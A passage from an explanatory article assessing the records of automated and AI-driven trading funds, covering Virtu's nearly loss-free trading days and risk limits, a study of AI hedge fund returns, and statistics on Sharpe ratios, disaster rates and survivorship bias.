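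Other automated funds did worse. In 2015, Aidyia, a Hong Kong company, launched a fully automated fund that traded US shares. Its programs were partly evolutionary, meaning they generated many strategies, kept the best and varied them. The fund returned 2% in two years, according to Best Practice AI's *Aidyia fully automates hedge fund trading using genetic evolutionary and other algorithms*. It is unclear whether or when the fund formally closed. Sentient Investment Management, a San Francisco hedge fund that used similar methods, closed in 2018.

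Growth in a fund's assets can look like a good record even when returns are poor. *AI in Asset Management and Rebellion Research* (2022) reports that Rebellion Research managed $2 million when it released an AI-based fund in 2006 and $21 million in 2021. That growth would mean a return of about 17% a year if no one had added or withdrawn money, but no return at all if investors had put in the additional $19 million.

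Exchange-traded funds avoid this problem because they have a public price. AIEQ, a US fund that uses AI to select shares, has traded since October 2017, and anyone can calculate its returns. But people can't tell from the price how often its managers changed the model or overrode it.

### Virtu's one losing day

Virtu Financial, a high-frequency market maker, has the best-known long record in automated trading, but it did not leave its systems alone. It lost money on only one of the 1,278 trading days from January 2009 to February 2014, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014), which it filed with the SEC before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue a company over false statements in such a document, so it is stronger evidence than a press release. A later filing extended the record to one losing day in 1,485, according to Melin, in *The Secret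 Success Sauce Inside Virtu Financial's S-1 Filing*.

The streak did not require good forecasts. In the first quarter of 2014 Virtu made about 3.2 million trades a day, and 49.6% of them did not make a profit. Suppose each trade wins or loses $1, independently of the others, and 50.4% of them win. The firm then makes an average of $25,600 a day, with a standard deviation of about $1,800. A losing day would be about 14 standard deviations below average, so it would practically never happen.

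Real trades vary in size and often win or lose together, so Virtu's results were less regular than this. Based on a chart in the filing, daily trading income averaged about $1.6 million, with a standard deviation of about $0.5 million. A bell curve with those values gives a loss on about one day in 1,000, close to the actual record. Trading income excludes costs such as salaries, so the firm as a whole could have lost money on a few more days.

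Nobody at Virtu, which had 151 employees at the end of 2013, approved individual orders, but every order passed through a risk system. If a strategy's revenue moved outside preset limits, the system froze the strategy and alerted managers and risk staff. Virtu accepted that this might cost it profits in very volatile markets. The system also continuously compared the firm's records with those of the exchanges, a check that would have exposed Knight Capital's runaway orders.

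| System | Who approves orders? | Who supervises or changes it? | Record | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Trader | Nobody, by the operator's account | Nobody, by the operator's account | Since December 2012; one partial year's return | Operator, unaudited |
| Next Alpha | Nobody, by the founder's account | People rebuilt it after the first loss | Lost $1 million in 2017, then gained 60% in 2018 and 40% to April 2020 | Founder |
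| XAI | Nobody, by the chief executive's account | Updates itself; staff may tune it every year or two | 38.6%, 0.2% and 16.3% in 2022 to 2024 | Manager, before fees |
| Aidyia | Nobody, according to a secondary account | Unclear | 2% in two years | Secondary account |
| Virtu | Nobody | Staff, with automatic limits on each strategy | One losing day in 1,278 | Filing with the SEC |

The records in the table don't show that supervision improves returns, because Virtu and the funds trade differently. Virtu earns a small margin on millions of trades, while the funds bet on the direction of prices and would have losing days even with supervision. Virtu's record also doesn't support leaving systems alone, since the firm achieved it partly through automatic limits and staff.

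### AI-driven hedge funds as a group

A larger sample is less affected by one operator's choice of what to publish. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) compares US hedge funds that use AI with those that do not. Its data cover 7,896 funds and returns from 2005 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

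The researchers labelled a fund "AI-driven" only if its strategy description explicitly mentioned using AI techniques to make predictions and trading signals. They used historical information for each year, so a fund that began to advertise its AI in 2023 would not count as an AI fund in 2010. They also had a language model classify more than 116,000 disclosures that investment advisers filed with the SEC. The categories ranged from "AI-Autonomous", where AI directly drives investment decisions, to disclosures that mention AI only as a risk.

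Before 2017, the AI-driven funds earned about 50 basis points a month more than other funds, or roughly 6% a year. After that, they had no statistically detectable advantage. The monthly advantage shrank by about 6 basis points each year. It also faded for the funds that had adopted AI early, despite their longer experience.

AI funds may belong to better firms, so the researchers also compared them with other funds run by the same adviser. The AI funds earned about 35 basis points a month more. This makes it more likely that the strategy, and not just the quality of the firm, produced the early advantage, although an adviser may still give its AI fund the best staff or the most attention.

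A system that never changes can become less profitable if other firms find the same pattern and trade on it, because prices adjust before the older system can profit. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple share-trading rule that earned about a quarter as much per day in 2006 as in 1998, although the rule stayed the same. Tech Trader's developer says the system does not rely on statistical patterns, which might make it harder to copy, but no published returns show whether its results have held up.

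AI-driven funds also moved together less than other funds. The average correlation between two funds' returns was 0.021 for AI-driven funds and 0.124 for other funds with the same broad type of strategy. If an investor split money equally among 100 funds, each with a yearly volatility of 10%, the portfolio's volatility would be about 1.8% at the lower correlation and 3.6% at the higher one. This is the best evidence from practice that AI funds have not so far crowded into the same trades.

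The abstract of an earlier version, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025), however, reported the opposite result, that AI funds moved together more than other funds. Because the finding reversed between versions, it probably depends on how the researchers choose and compare the funds. Funds that move together little on average over many ordinary months could also still lose money in the same week. The study can't measure the effect of leaving a system alone either, because a fund counted as AI-driven even if managers reviewed every trade.

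AI-driven funds still made up only 2.7% of the sample in 2023 and held about $12 billion in 2024. For now, newer uses of AI keep people more involved. *Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds adopting generative AI earned 2% to 4% more a year than those that did not. Many adopters probably use it to help analysts read documents, which is different from leaving a program to trade.

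### How many years it takes to show skill

Investors often judge a record by its Sharpe ratio, which compares the average gain with how much the returns vary:

Sharpe ratio = (average yearly return − return on cash) / yearly volatility

A fund that beats cash by 5% a year with a volatility of 10% has a ratio of 0.5. Even a fund with no skill will have a positive ratio about half the time, by luck. To see how easily luck could explain a record, researchers divide the average gain by its standard error, which gives the t-statistic. If each year's result is independent of the last, the standard error is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years, so:

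t = Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

A t-statistic of about 2 is the usual threshold for ruling out luck. Reaching it takes (2 / Sharpe ratio)² years.

| Sharpe ratio | Years to reach a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

Sixteen years is an optimistic estimate for a ratio of 0.5. Luck can lower the measured ratio as easily as raise it, so a fund that really has this much skill would have only an even chance of passing the test by then, and would need about 32 years for an 80% chance. Checking results daily instead of yearly doesn't shorten the wait for a given ratio, because the average gain still depends on how far prices moved over the whole period.

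XAI returned an average of about 18% a year over its three complete years, roughly 14 percentage points more than cash. At its stated volatility target of 15%, that gives a Sharpe ratio close to 1 and a t-statistic of about 1.7, even before fees. Virtu's average daily income was about three times its standard deviation, so a few weeks of results would have ruled out luck. If Tech Trader had a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, its expected t-statistic after 11 years would be about 1.7, but outsiders can't calculate the actual t-statistic from part of a single year's results.

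Some trading programmes have run long enough to distinguish skill from luck. According to FundPeak's database profile *Eckhardt Trading Company*, a futures programme that started in August 1991 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.65 by late 2024. Over 33 years that gives a t-statistic of about 3.7, which luck alone would very rarely produce. Yet the programme lost 6.7% in 2023 and made almost nothing in the first 11 months of 2024, so even a convincing record is a poor guide to the next year or two. We also can't tell from the returns how much of the performance came from the original rules and how much from any revisions people made over the decades.

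### What years without a disaster rule out

The Sharpe ratio describes ordinary gains and losses. An owner who leaves a system alone may be more worried about a rare disaster, such as a fault that loses half the fund. Suppose disasters happen at random at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is:

e^(−λT)

An unblemished record is compatible with any rate that leaves it a reasonable chance of happening. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

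λ = −ln(0.05) / T, or about 3 / T

After 11 years without a disaster, the upper limit on the disaster rate is about 0.27 a year, or one every 3.7 years. If each disaster cost half the fund, that rate would mean an average loss of nearly 14% a year, more than most funds earn. The true rate is probably much lower, but the record alone can't establish that.

| Period without a disaster | Years | Highest yearly rate at 95% confidence |
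|---|---|---|
| Virtu, January 2009 to February 2014 | About 5 | 0.59 |
| Knight's faulty Power Peg code, 2005 to July 2012 | About 7 | 0.43 |
| Tech Trader, if its operators are right | 11 | 0.27 |
| Record needed to rule out more than one in 100 years | 300 | 0.01 |

Many serious faults come with software updates or unusual market conditions instead of arising independently on each trade, so Virtu's million-trade days don't help here. Watching many systems at once can help, since thirty separate systems that each ran for ten years without a disaster would provide 300 years of experience. But if they used the same code, one hidden fault could affect all of them, and their record would be much weaker evidence of safety.

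The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. Knight's code was harmless for seven years only because nothing triggered it. Leaving a system unchanged avoids the danger of a faulty update, but the system still faces new conditions that its developer never tested, such as a change in market rules or a data feed in a new format.

Tech Trader's 11 years of trading may have included a disaster. Outsiders don't have its yearly returns, so they can't tell how large its worst drawdown was. A fund can lose half its value and keep trading, especially if its owners provided most of the money.

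### Survival without skill

A system that has lasted for years gets attention because it lasted. Suppose developers launch 100 systems with no skill at all, and each has a 20% chance of closing every year. The number still running after 11 years is, on average:

100 × 0.8¹¹ ≈ 8.6

About nine systems would survive, and each owner could truthfully claim more than a decade of autonomous trading. The chance that at least one survives is over 99.9%.

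Some of the survivors would also have impressive returns. Over 11 years, luck typically moves a measured Sharpe ratio by about 0.3 in either direction. The best of nine systems with no skill would therefore have an expected ratio of about 0.45, nearly as high as that of the fund in the earlier example that beats cash by 5% a year. In practice, systems usually close after losing money, which also raises the survivors' average.

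Few people would have heard of Next Alpha if its partners had given up after losing their first $1 million, but they tried again and its failure became public. Nobody knows how many other developers lost a similar sum in 2017 and stopped, so nobody can calculate what share of unattended systems succeed. Contests between language-model agents avoid this problem by naming every entrant at the start and publishing the losers' results too.
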